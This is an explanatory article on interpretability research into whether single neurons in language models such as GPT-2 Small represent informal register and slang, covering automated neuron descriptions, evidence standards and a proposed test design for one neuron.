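# How language models represent informal register and slang in individual neurons

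## Register, slang and what a neuron can be said to represent

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Good prediction depends on how a text is written as well as on its subject. For example, "that movie was" is more likely to be followed by "fire" in a chat between friends than in a newspaper review. Linguists call this kind of variation register. A model's predictions change with register, so the network must carry some information about it. Researchers have looked for that information in single units, mainly in neurons, the small computing elements that make up a large part of a model. Several groups have reported units that respond to casual writing or to slang.

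Reports of neurons that respond to informal text are hard to interpret because casual writing differs from formal writing in many ways. It has its own words and spellings, favours certain topics, often reflects how a particular group speaks, and can be more openly emotional. A neuron that responds to any one of these features will respond to a good deal of casual text. Deciding whether it tracks register itself or a feature that often accompanies it depends on what counts as register, what the neuron computes, and which tests the researchers ran.

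### Register and the things that travel with it

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad define a register as a variety of language that belongs to a particular situation of use, including people's purposes in that situation. They describe a register by its situation, the linguistic features common in it, and the function that connects the two. In face-to-face conversation, for example, people take turns and talk largely about their own lives, so "I", "you" and questions are frequent. Other registers use these features too, and conversation is distinguished by how often they occur, so a single word is usually weak evidence of it.

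Informal register is the broad, fairly stable casual way of speaking and writing, and it shows in word choice, spelling, grammar and tone. Biber and Conrad give the example "ok, see ya later", which is an ordinary way to end a conversation but would be almost inconceivable at the end of a textbook. Slang is informal vocabulary, often short-lived and tied to a group. It is only one part of informal register, and much casual text contains none.

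Genre, in Biber and Conrad's usage, concerns the conventions that shape a complete text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. A genre marker may occur only once in a text. A dialect is the variety of a language used by a group defined by region, class or ethnicity. People mostly keep their dialect from one situation to the next but change register. Internet spelling concerns only written form. *Adapting Sequence to Sequence models for Text Normalization in Social Media* (2019) lists abbreviations, phonetic substitutions and acronyms among the non-standard forms.

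It is possible to write sentences that pull these properties apart, along with topic and enthusiasm:

| Property | Sentence | Why the other properties are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informal register | "gonna be late, sorry" | Any English speaker might write it; it has no slang |
| Slang | "The court finds that 'weed' in Exhibit 4 means cannabis." | The surrounding prose is a formal ruling |
| Internet spelling | "The tenant shall pay the rent b4 the first of each month." | The wording is that of a lease |
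| Genre | "Once upon a time there lived a miller." | A story convention in standard English |
| Dialect | "We have decided to prepone the meeting to 10 AM." | Indian English, but normal office prose |
| Topic | "The video game sold four million copies." | A subject of casual chat in neutral words |
| Enthusiasm | "The orchestra gave a magnificent performance!" | Strong feeling in formal vocabulary |

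Some of these sentences are contrived. Almost nobody writes "b4" in a lease, and in ordinary text these properties usually occur together. Researchers also define the categories differently. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026), the source of the "prepone" example, classes the word as colloquial, although the sentence would pass in an office memo. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that there is no agreed definition of a misspelling, since "labor" and "labour" are each standard somewhere, and that software that normalises spelling can erase traits of dialect along with the errors. Slang and dialect also overlap. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026) compiles 118 terms from queer slang and identity vocabulary, with a separate label for words such as "slay" and "tea", which also circulate in African American Vernacular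 English or in fan communities. Terms with that label account for 612 of the 1,024 example sentences in the dataset.

### What one neuron computes

These models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or fragments of words). For example, "Trending" may become "Trend" and "ing". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the start of that token's residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the resulting vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores into probabilities for the next token.

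Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token's vector separately. The neurons are the hidden units of the feed-forward part, so any information about an earlier "lol" that affects a neuron at the word "fire" must have come through attention. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes three neurons that activate on the same token, "die", in different contexts. One activates when the text is German, one when it is Dutch and one when it is Afrikaans, and none activates on the English verb.

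For a single neuron at a single token, the calculation is short:

a = f(r · x + b)

amount added to the residual stream = a × w

Here x is a rescaled copy of the residual stream at that token, r is the neuron's list of input weights, b is a constant, f is the activation function and w is the list of output weights. The product r · x measures how far the current state points in the direction r, and it is the only information the neuron takes from x. The function f leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. The usual choice in older models, GeLU, is close to z × sigmoid(1.7z), so an input of 2 gives about 1.94 and an input of −2 gives about −0.06. The result, a, is the neuron's activation, which is a single number for each token. The neuron then adds w, scaled by a, to the residual stream.

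GPT-2 works this way. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 multiply f(r · x) by a second weighted sum of x, so their neurons can take large negative values as well as large positive ones. In these models, saying that a neuron fires is ambiguous unless we also give the sign of its value.

In a model with only one layer, multiplying a neuron's output weights w by the matrix that produces the final scores shows which next tokens the neuron makes more likely. Elhage and colleagues did this for a neuron that appeared to fire on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. The neuron raised the scores of tokens typical of random mixed-case strings and lowered those of common English words, which is consistent with the text it appeared to respond to. This check is weaker in a deeper model, because later layers also receive the neuron's output and may use it differently.

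Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responded to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network has to represent more properties than it has neurons, so it spreads them across shared ones. If that is right, informal register need not have its own neuron. This is one reason some researchers instead study features, which are the units of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal state into a sum of many directions.

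A claim that a unit represents informal register should mean that its activation follows register across the ordinary range of texts, and that the rest of the model uses that activation as information about register.

### Four grades of evidence

The weakest grade of evidence is response, meaning that the unit fires on informal text. Researchers usually establish it by running a large body of text through the model and reading the passages that activate the unit most strongly. Elhage and colleagues gave evaluators about 20 snippets per neuron and one or two minutes to find a rule that covered at least 80% of the strongest firings. Roughly 35% of neurons in their ordinary models passed. The researchers acknowledged that evaluators hardly ever saw text that fitted the rule but did not activate the neuron. In a note added after publication, they were more pessimistic about whether clean behaviour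 at high activations reveals much about the rest of the range.

Selectivity is a stronger grade: the unit fires on informal text and on little else. It takes two numbers to express. Precision is the share of a unit's firings that fall on informal text, and recall is the share of informal text on which the unit fires. Suppose that a researcher labels 10,000 passages by hand and records whether a neuron exceeds some chosen activation in each (the counts are invented):

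| | Informal | Not informal | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neuron fires | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Neuron silent | 700 | 8,900 | 9,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Precision is 300 out of 400, or 75%, and recall is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. The neuron misses most casual writing, even though a list of its top passages might look flawless.

Precision and recall both depend on the cut-off the researcher chooses for "fires". Raising it usually improves precision and either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. Precision also depends on the share of informal text the researcher includes in the sample, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without that share. If half of the 10,000 passages were informal and the neuron fired at the same rates as before, it would fire on 1,500 informal passages and about 56 others, and its precision would rise to 96%.

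A neuron can easily respond to informal text without being selective for it. The 20 passages that activate a polysemantic neuron most strongly may be casual chat, even though the neuron also has thousands of weaker activations on computer code.

A unit meets the next grade, control, if it still follows register when words, topic and feeling stay the same. High precision and recall are not enough to show this. A neuron that responds to a missing capital letter at the start of a sentence could score well on web text but would miss "Gonna be late, sorry", which is informal but capitalized. The choice of comparison texts can also distort a neuron's score, as it can in tests of slang detection. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Informal Language Processing*, noted that earlier tests took their slang sentences from slang dictionaries and their ordinary sentences from news. A system could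 pass by telling a dictionary example from a news story. Sun and colleagues took both kinds of sentence from film subtitles instead.

No single pair of sentences can vary register while holding everything else constant, because word choice is part of register. Researchers therefore need a set of comparisons: the same word in casual and formal contexts, different casual words on one topic, and a flat casual sentence against an excited formal one. Words with both a literal and a slang sense are useful for the first comparison. A unit that represents informal register should track it in every comparison, whereas a unit that responds to "gonna" or to excitement will fail to do so in at least one.

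Finally, researchers can intervene on the model through ablation or steering. Ablation means switching a unit off, or fixing its activation at some value such as its average, to see how the output changes. Steering means adding a direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. The two are closely related because adding c × w at a neuron's layer, where w is the neuron's output weight vector, has the same effect as raising that neuron's activation by c. If a unit represents informal register, ablating it should make casual continuations less likely where the context calls for them, and raising its activation should make the prose more casual without changing its content.

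A neuron can pass every control and still show no visible effect when it is altered. Later layers may never use the information it holds, or many other neurons may carry the same information. It is more tempting to make the opposite mistake and treat a visible effect as proof that the neuron represents register. Turning up a neuron whose output weights favour "gonna" and "lol" will make text look casual, even if the neuron tracks only a handful of words. A very strong intervention can also make the text incoherent, and an automatic formality score may well rate incoherent text as informal. A convincing intervention therefore needs a comparison with randomly chosen neurons and a check that the text still makes sense. The result adds to the evidence from controls but does not replace it.

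### What behaviour alone shows about slang

Most research on language models and slang has studied the models' output rather than their individual units. Sun and colleagues built the first large public benchmark for slang, with sentences from 100 British and American films. GPT-4, with no training on the task, identified the sentences that contained slang with a precision of 88.2% and a recall of 80.9%. GPT-3.5, after further training on labelled examples, reached 84.3% and 96.8%. These models are now old, but a result from GPT-3 suggests that a model can predict a slang word without identifying it as slang. In a line of dialogue, GPT-3 gave "pissed" about 1.6 times the probability of "angry", but when asked whether the sentence contained slang, it gave "yes" a probability of only 39%. All the models the researchers checked tended to flag rarer usages as slang and miss familiar ones, although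 the correlation for GPT-3 was weak and rested on 32 examples.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3's vectors for dictionary definitions placed a word's slang meaning near its conventional one, such as "something excellent" near "burning brightly" for "blazing". GPT-3 did no better than much simpler systems. They concluded that they had no evidence that GPT "represents or encodes slang as a special form of language", and suggested that it may treat slang uses as rare meanings of words. Because they had no access to the model's inner layers, the result does not rule out a slang neuron, but it does show that good performance on slang is no reason to assume one exists.

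Later models do better on meaning. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, report that GPT-4o chose the correct definition from four options for 98.9% of usages from a slang dictionary, and the small Llama-3-8B for 91.0%. When generating slang, both models coined new words far more readily than people do. GPT-4o's definitions also tended to concern energy, excitement and playfulness, whereas the human dictionary had more sex and profanity. Wu and Sun suspect that training against offensive output caused this difference in topics. If a model writes the test sentences for a slang neuron, the slang sentences may therefore be unusually cheerful, and a neuron that responds to enthusiasm would then be mistaken for one that responds to slang.

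Much of language models' current accuracy in defining slang depends on context. Denitto and Savoldi checked 50 definitions by hand for each model and condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined 70% of queer slang and identity terms correctly from the term alone, and 100% when the prompt named the field and supplied an example sentence. Llama 4 Scout improved from 64% to 90%. Without context, the models tended to give a word like "bear" its everyday meaning.

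A network could define slang correctly without a unit for register. It could store "excellent" as one more sense of "blazing" and "cannabis" as one more sense of "weed", with nothing in common between the entries. A network could equally represent register without storing the meanings of individual slang terms, and the errors that Dilsiz and colleagues collected come close to this. They asked seven small models to fill in a missing piece of Australian or Indian slang. The models produced the exact expression about 2% of the time, and chose it from four options 49% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Among the worst answers from one of the better models, a common error was to keep the tone or attitude of the sentence but replace the regional expression with a generic one.

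## One GPT-2 neuron with three descriptions

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Neuron 818 in layer 6 is one of the units that people have linked to informal language. Its page on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues the internal units of language models, lists three descriptions of what it responds to:

- "informal or colloquial words and phrases", written by GPT-4 Turbo;
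- awkward grammar or informal phrasing, especially errors such as a missing apostrophe in "can't", uploaded by a user;
- "can't" and the word after it, "EXCLUDING the apostrophe", generally after the word "why", also uploaded by a user.

If the informal-words description is right, the neuron may represent informal register, or at least its vocabulary. If the spelling description is right, it mostly detects careless typing. If the "can't" description is right, it responds to a short phrase and has little to do with register. A line such as "why cant I log in" fits all three because it is casual, misspelled and contains the phrase. None of the descriptions has a score on Neuronpedia, so the page doesn't show how well any of them fits.

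The "can't" description is also ambiguous. The neuron might fire on the letters around the apostrophe but not on the apostrophe itself, or it might fire only when the writer has typed "cant". Such vagueness is common. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, and found that more than 30% contained the phrase "related to". One was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza.

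### How a language model describes a neuron

Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site's blog, traces its origin to the summer of 2023, when it began as a reference for GPT-2 Small's neurons. It drew on data and code from OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had just automated the work of describing neurons. Their procedure has four steps:

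1. Run a large body of text through the model that contains the neuron, and keep the excerpts with the highest activations.
2. Give these excerpts to a second model, the explainer, as a list of tokens paired with their activations on a scale from 0 to 10. Ask it for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the description to a third model, the simulator, together with other excerpts whose activations it cannot see. The simulator predicts an activation for every token.
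4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This number is the description's score.

A label beside GPT-4 Turbo's description of neuron 818 indicates that it came from the paired format in step 2. The formula for the score is the standard one for correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the real activation at token i, pᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in proportion to the real values, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

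Consider a neuron that fires on "cant" and the next word in the line "lol why cant we leave". All the numbers in this example are invented, and it treats each word as one token:

| | lol | why | cant | we | leave | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "informal words" | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Predicted from "awkward or misspelled" | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
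| Predicted from "'can't' and the next word" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0.99 |

In the informal-words row, the real and predicted activations both average 3. The real activations differ from that average by −3, −3, 6, 3 and −3, and the predictions by 6, −3, 3, −3 and −3. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 9. Each set of squared differences adds up to 72, so the score is 9/72, or about 0.13.

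If the first word were "so" instead of "lol", the neuron would behave as before, but a simulator using the informal-words description would predict 0 for that word, and the score would rise to 0.79. The description would be no more accurate, but the error would no longer show because the new line has no informal word on which the neuron doesn't activate. A score therefore depends heavily on which excerpts the researchers use.

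Bills and colleagues applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. The average score was 0.151. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the description accounted for more than half of the variance in activations for only 5,203 of these neurons, or about 1.7%. Human descriptions were better than GPT-4's, and GPT-4's improved when the researchers asked it to think of counterexamples and revise.

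Leo Gao, a researcher on the project, was the first to notice that the explanations were overly broad, according to the project's contribution notes. This is a reason to be cautious about "informal or colloquial words and phrases", the broadest of the three descriptions of neuron 818. OpenAI also acknowledged that even a high-scoring description could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it is based only on a correlation.

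### Trained describers and what came after them

Bills and colleagues gave general-purpose models written instructions to act as explainer and simulator. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, an AI research laboratory, trained models for both jobs. They described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Because Llama's neurons can take large values of either sign, they described each neuron's strongest positive and strongest negative activations separately.

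For each description, the explainer read 10 to 20 excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and proposed 25 candidates. The trained simulator then used each candidate to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts, and the best-scoring candidate was selected. The explainer had been trained on the candidates selected in an earlier round. The whole process cost about $0.046 per neuron.

A neuron in the model's last layer shows why it helps to have several candidate descriptions. Its strongest excerpts included a notice to shareholders in capital letters and a software bug report. A candidate description about technical information or official documentation scored 0.01, while one listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The first description identified a type of document, but the neuron was mostly responding to the letters "ab". Neuron 818 could similarly be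 responding to "cant" rather than to casual writing.

To check the quality of the automatic descriptions, Choi and colleagues had a human expert describe 100 randomly chosen neurons. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. This comparison slightly favours the automatic descriptions, because the simulator was trained on machine-written ones. With a simulator without that training, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the drop shows that a score depends on the simulator as well as the description. For the same reason, 0.61 is not directly comparable with the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, which also came from a different model and different text.

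Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) later built an open pipeline for describing the features of sparse autoencoders and added five new ways to score a description, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) returned to human judges and developed a cheaper and more accurate way to collect crowd ratings, which can be noisy and expensive. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides the work among several AI agents and is meant for polysemantic neurons, which a single short description fits badly. Its first agent still starts from the excerpts with high activations.

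Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced the natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations without needing a list of excerpts. One model, the verbalizer, turns a model's activations at a token into a passage of text, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activations from that text. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the text must have preserved much of the information in them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents with access to this tool did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. This is evidence that the tool is useful in an audit, but it doesn't show that the tool labels a single unit correctly.

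In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post that shares Anthropic's title, Lin and Chanin (2026) describe using the tool on single units at Neuronpedia. They gave the verbalizer the vectors of individual sparse-autoencoder features, and it sometimes produced reasonable labels. They do not know why this works, and they warn that the tool can confabulate. They also tried using it to score existing descriptions. The methods that worked acceptably compare the wording of a description with that of the verbalizer's text. A high score means that the two agree, but these methods do not check when the unit fires.

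When Lin and Chanin wrote, Neuronpedia offered these autoencoders for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B but not for GPT-2 Small. Even with a GPT-2 Small version, it is unclear how well the approach would work on neuron 818. The obvious vector to give the verbalizer is the neuron's output weights, but the resulting text would be about what the neuron adds to the residual stream, while the three descriptions are about what makes it fire.

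### Why the strongest examples can mislead

The excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly depend on which text researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared the top sentences from different corpora for the same neuron in BERT, an older language model that reads a whole sentence at once. For neuron 221, the top sentences from any one corpus seemed to share a clear pattern, but the pattern differed between corpora. The researchers found about 2.5 patterns per neuron.

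"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to the corpora, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space, where, roughly, sentences with similar content lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, even if the direction has no simple meaning.

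The same thing could happen with neuron 818. Suppose it tracks casual writing, and someone looks for its strongest excerpts in posts from a technical help forum. Many of them might begin "why cant I", because casual posts there often do, and the person would reasonably conclude that the neuron detects that phrase. If the neuron instead detects only the phrase, the excerpts will still all look informal, and the person could wrongly conclude that it tracks casual writing.

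Huang and colleagues tested how reliably a high score rules out such mistakes. They randomly sampled 300 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons that had scored at least 0.8, which are among the top 0.6% of the whole set. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the description.

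The neuron fired on 64% of the text that fitted its description, and the description fitted 50% of the text on which the neuron fired. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall because they treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires. If we instead treat the neuron as a detector of the property, as in the earlier example of 10,000 passages, 64% is the recall and 50% is the precision.

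One neuron with the description "days of the week" fired, as expected, in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening. But it did not fire in a sentence about Thursday, and it did fire in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among the 300 descriptions, those with higher original scores did not do better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). But all of the original scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow makes any relationship hard to detect.

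Defenders of automatic description reasonably reply that scoring should use random text and text the explainer has not seen. Bills and colleagues scored each description on five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. Choi and colleagues used 20 top excerpts and five random ones, including the random ones to penalize broad descriptions. They also used separate sets of text for writing descriptions, choosing the best one and final testing. On 100 random neurons, scores on the final test differed by only 0.04 on average from those used to choose the best description, so there was little sign that the chosen descriptions had won by luck. OpenAI also released each neuron's strongest excerpts along with samples from several activation levels, so other researchers can check the middle of the range.

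How much five random excerpts help depends on the kind of error. Suppose that a description wrongly covers some type of text on which the neuron is silent, and that this type appears in a share s of all excerpts. The chance that at least one of five random excerpts contains it is:

1 − (1 − s)⁵

If informal words appear in 20% of excerpts, the chance is 67%. Random text is therefore fairly likely to expose the informal-words description if the neuron responds only to "can't". But suppose that "can't" without "why" appears in just 2% of excerpts. The chance of drawing an example is then about 10%, and the score will usually fail to reveal whether "why" matters. (Both shares are invented, but Huang and colleagues make the same argument with a neuron that fires on "2000" and a description that also covers "2001".)

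Testing a description on text that the explainer has not seen helps catch one that fits a few excerpts by accident. If the new text comes from the same corpus, however, the test will miss the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, because the new excerpts will have the same narrow pattern as the old ones. Most of the text used for the Transluce scores also came from the top of the activation range. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may not represent a neuron's full behaviour, and they found "bible" neurons active on text with no connection to the Bible. *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that users can test sparse-autoencoder features on new text because the strongest examples are misleading.

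### A test for neuron 818

Removing "why" and measuring the neuron's activation would test more directly whether the word matters. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of editing for a small six-layer model. The program takes an excerpt that strongly activates a neuron and finds the token with the highest activation. It removes all the text before that token, then restores it one token at a time, working backwards, until the activation reaches at least half its original value. It then blanks out each remaining token separately to find which ones affect the activation. Finally, it replaces those tokens with plausible substitutes from another language model and keeps the versions that still activate the neuron. From these it builds a graph of the words on which the neuron fires and the earlier words required for it to fire.

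Such a graph can also predict where a neuron will fire. Foote and colleagues tested the predictions with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.68 for neurons in the first layer and fell steadily to 0.37 in the last. These scores probably overstate the graphs' accuracy, because the test excerpts all came from the top 20 for each neuron and the calculation left out tokens on which the neuron did not fire. They also used a model designed to encourage each neuron to respond to only one thing, and GPT-2 lacks that design.

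For neuron 818, this method would quickly show whether "cant" activates the neuron only after "why". It would be less useful for testing the informal-words description, because the graph matches exact tokens and cannot represent a general property such as casualness. A neuron that tracked register would produce a very large graph. Telling the three descriptions apart therefore requires sentences that vary register and wording independently.

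One suitable design starts from the question "Why can't you guys just chill?" and changes four things about it. The wording can be casual ("you guys just chill") or more formal ("the committee approve the application"). The contraction can have its apostrophe or lack it. It can be "can't" or "won't", and the first word can be "Why" or "But". This gives 16 sentences, all with a capital letter and a question mark so that neither can explain a difference between them. The table shows what each description predicts for the eight that begin with "Why":

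| Sentence | Informal words | Awkward or misspelled | "Can't" and the next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why can't you guys just chill? | strong | some | strong |
| Why cant you guys just chill? | strong | strong | strong |
| Why won't you guys just chill? | strong | some | none |
| Why wont you guys just chill? | strong | strong | none |
| Why can't the committee approve the application? | weak | none | strong |
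| Why cant the committee approve the application? | weak | strong | strong |
| Why won't the committee approve the application? | weak | none | none |
| Why wont the committee approve the application? | weak | strong | none |

The informal-words column has "weak" for the formal sentences because a contraction is slightly informal. The other eight sentences have "But" instead of "Why". The informal-words and spelling descriptions make the same predictions for these as before. The "can't" description now predicts a weaker response to "can't" and "cant", since it mentions "why" only as the usual context. It still predicts no response to "won't" or "wont".

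These predictions assume that "EXCLUDING the apostrophe" refers to where in the word the neuron fires. If the phrase means that the neuron fires only on the spelling "cant", the "can't" column should have "strong" only in the two rows with "cant". That column would then resemble the spelling column, and the rows with "wont" would best distinguish the two descriptions.

Where the neuron fires matters as well as how strongly, so a researcher should record its activation at every token. The neuron should fire on "guys" and "chill" if the informal-words description is right, and on "can't" and the word after it if the "can't" description is right. GPT-2 splits "can't" into "can" and "'t" when the apostrophe is straight, but separates a curly apostrophe from the letters around it. The test should include both kinds, or a difference in typography could be mistaken for a difference in spelling.

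The effect of wording is the average activation in the eight casual sentences minus the average in the eight formal ones. The same method gives the effects of the apostrophe, the choice of contraction and "Why". One set of 16 sentences is too few, because a large effect of wording might come from the word "chill" alone. Several dozen sets on different topics, with different casual words, would make that much less likely.

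All 16 sentences contain a negative contraction, so the test also needs sentences without one. "Gonna be late, sorry" is casual but has no "can't", no missing apostrophe and no "why". If neuron 818 does not activate on many such sentences, it does not track informal register in general, however strongly it responds to "you guys just chill". A formal sentence such as "The committee cannot approve the application" would show whether the neuron responds to the meaning of "can't" or only to the contracted form.

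Each description may be partly right, because neuron 818 may respond both to "why cant" and to some unrelated set of casual words. Foote and colleagues found a neuron with this kind of mixed response. Its graph fell into three separate parts, one for a Dutch phrase, one for variations on "a fun, over the top" and one for a Swedish phrase. A large effect of "can't" together with a separate effect of casual wording in the "won't" sentences would suggest that neuron 818 is also mixed.

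Even clear evidence that the neuron responds to register would not show that GPT-2 uses its activation as information about register. Huang and colleagues tested for this kind of use in GPT-2 XL by replacing activations with values from another input. For example, they might run the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but give a neuron that carries information about years the value it takes when the year is 2000. If the model relies on that neuron, it should answer 2001. On most tasks, with the exception of numbers, groups of neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had no more effect than random groups. Groups chosen by their measured activations did much better, but typically contained hundreds of neurons. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

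## Neurons that respond to the kind of text a passage is

A context neuron responds to a property of the surrounding passage, such as its language or genre, and can fire on nearly every token in it. A neuron that represents informal register should stay active throughout a casual passage, even at words such as "the" and "table", which are just as common in formal prose. Neuron 818 may instead respond only to particular words or spellings.

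Researchers first found large numbers of context neurons by running labelled text through a model. More recent work starts from the model's weights. It explains how a neuron can keep track of a passage and has found several neurons in GPT-2 Small with a largely informal vocabulary.

### Probes with only a few neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's internal activations. A probe that reads a whole layer can show that the layer carries the information, but not which neurons carry it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, therefore limited each probe to k neurons and reduced k from 256 to 1. They tested more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

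For properties of a whole passage, they took excerpts of up to 512 tokens and averaged each neuron's activation over the excerpt. With k = 1, the probe is:

probability that the passage has the property = sigmoid(c × ā + d)

Here ā is one neuron's average activation, and c and d are constants fitted to labelled examples. In effect, the probe sets a cut-off on that neuron's average activation.

Choosing the neurons is harder when k is larger than 1. A layer of the largest Pythia model has 16,384 neurons, which form about 134 million pairs. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between passages with and without the property. They then trained a probe on these neurons, and repeatedly dropped those with the smallest coefficients and retrained it. For small k, they also used an optimisation method guaranteed to find the best set among the remaining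 neurons.

One group of probes classified parliamentary proceedings by language (Swedish, Portuguese, German, English, French, Spanish, Greek, Italian or Dutch). Another classified passages by source, with nine possible sources. Three of these are fairly informal: the technology forum Hacker News, emails from the energy company Enron, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The other six are computer code, medical abstracts, Wikipedia, court opinions, scientific preprints and patents.

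Gurnee and colleagues scored the probes with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. They summarized the scores by taking the best layer in each model and averaging over all nine sources, so a good average could hide a poor result for Hacker News or Enron. The three context neurons in their main analysis respond to French, to code in the programming language Go, and to US patents, none of which is informal.

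A high score for Hacker News alone would not be good evidence that a neuron tracks informal register. Each source supplied about one passage in nine, so a probe that labelled every passage as Hacker News would have a precision of 1/9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.2. Suppose a neuron tracks informal register perfectly, and Hacker News, Enron and Stack Exchange are the only informal sources. As a detector of Hacker News, it would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/3, because it fires just as often on the other two sources, so its F1 would be 0.5. A neuron that responds to talk of software start-ups could easily score higher, and the search would then select it instead.

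Pooling the three informal sources and looking for a neuron that separates them from the other six isn't enough, because the result would depend heavily on the comparison text. Gurnee and colleagues explain this problem with the example of politicians. If a dataset contains only the names of politicians and of other people, a probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for anything political. With politicians' names and random words, it can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people. For informal register, the dataset would need formal text about software and business, as well as casual text about other subjects.

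Their probes sometimes selected the wrong kind of neuron. A probe for ice hockey players found what appears to be a neuron for Canada. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the random comparison text to affect the score much.

The right unit to study may also depend on the size of the model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model might replace a general neuron for words in capitals with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. Only the neuron for shouting would have much to do with informal writing. Similarly, a model might have separate neurons for chat, profanity and fan forums but none for informal register as a whole. A probe would then need several neurons to work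 well. The same pattern could arise if the model spread a single representation of register over several polysemantic neurons.

### What a French neuron does

A neuron that fires only on French nouns would still have a fairly high average activation over French text, so Gurnee and colleagues recorded the French neuron's activation at every token and found that it fired on French tokens in general. They then ablated the neuron by fixing its activation at 0 throughout, and measured the change in the model's loss. Loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a higher loss means worse predictions.

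In the smallest model, the loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while the loss on other text barely changed. If the loss started at 3 (an invented figure), it rose by 0.24, which means the model gave the correct token about 21% less probability on average. In the largest model, the loss on French text rose by only 0.2%, which would lower the probability by about 0.6% from the same starting loss. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so the largest has many more that could carry the same information.

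Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron fires on it only in Go code, so it gives later layers information that the token itself lacks. Other context neurons may serve the same purpose. A neuron for informal register could similarly help the model interpret a word such as "sick", whose likely meaning depends on who is writing to whom.

Even these neurons don't match human categories exactly. Many of the code neurons don't fire on comments in the code, and the French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French. Gurnee and colleagues point out that all the text in the language test was similar in style and topic. The French neuron might therefore respond to something narrower, such as the French of parliamentary debates. The test doesn't show how it behaves on French text messages.

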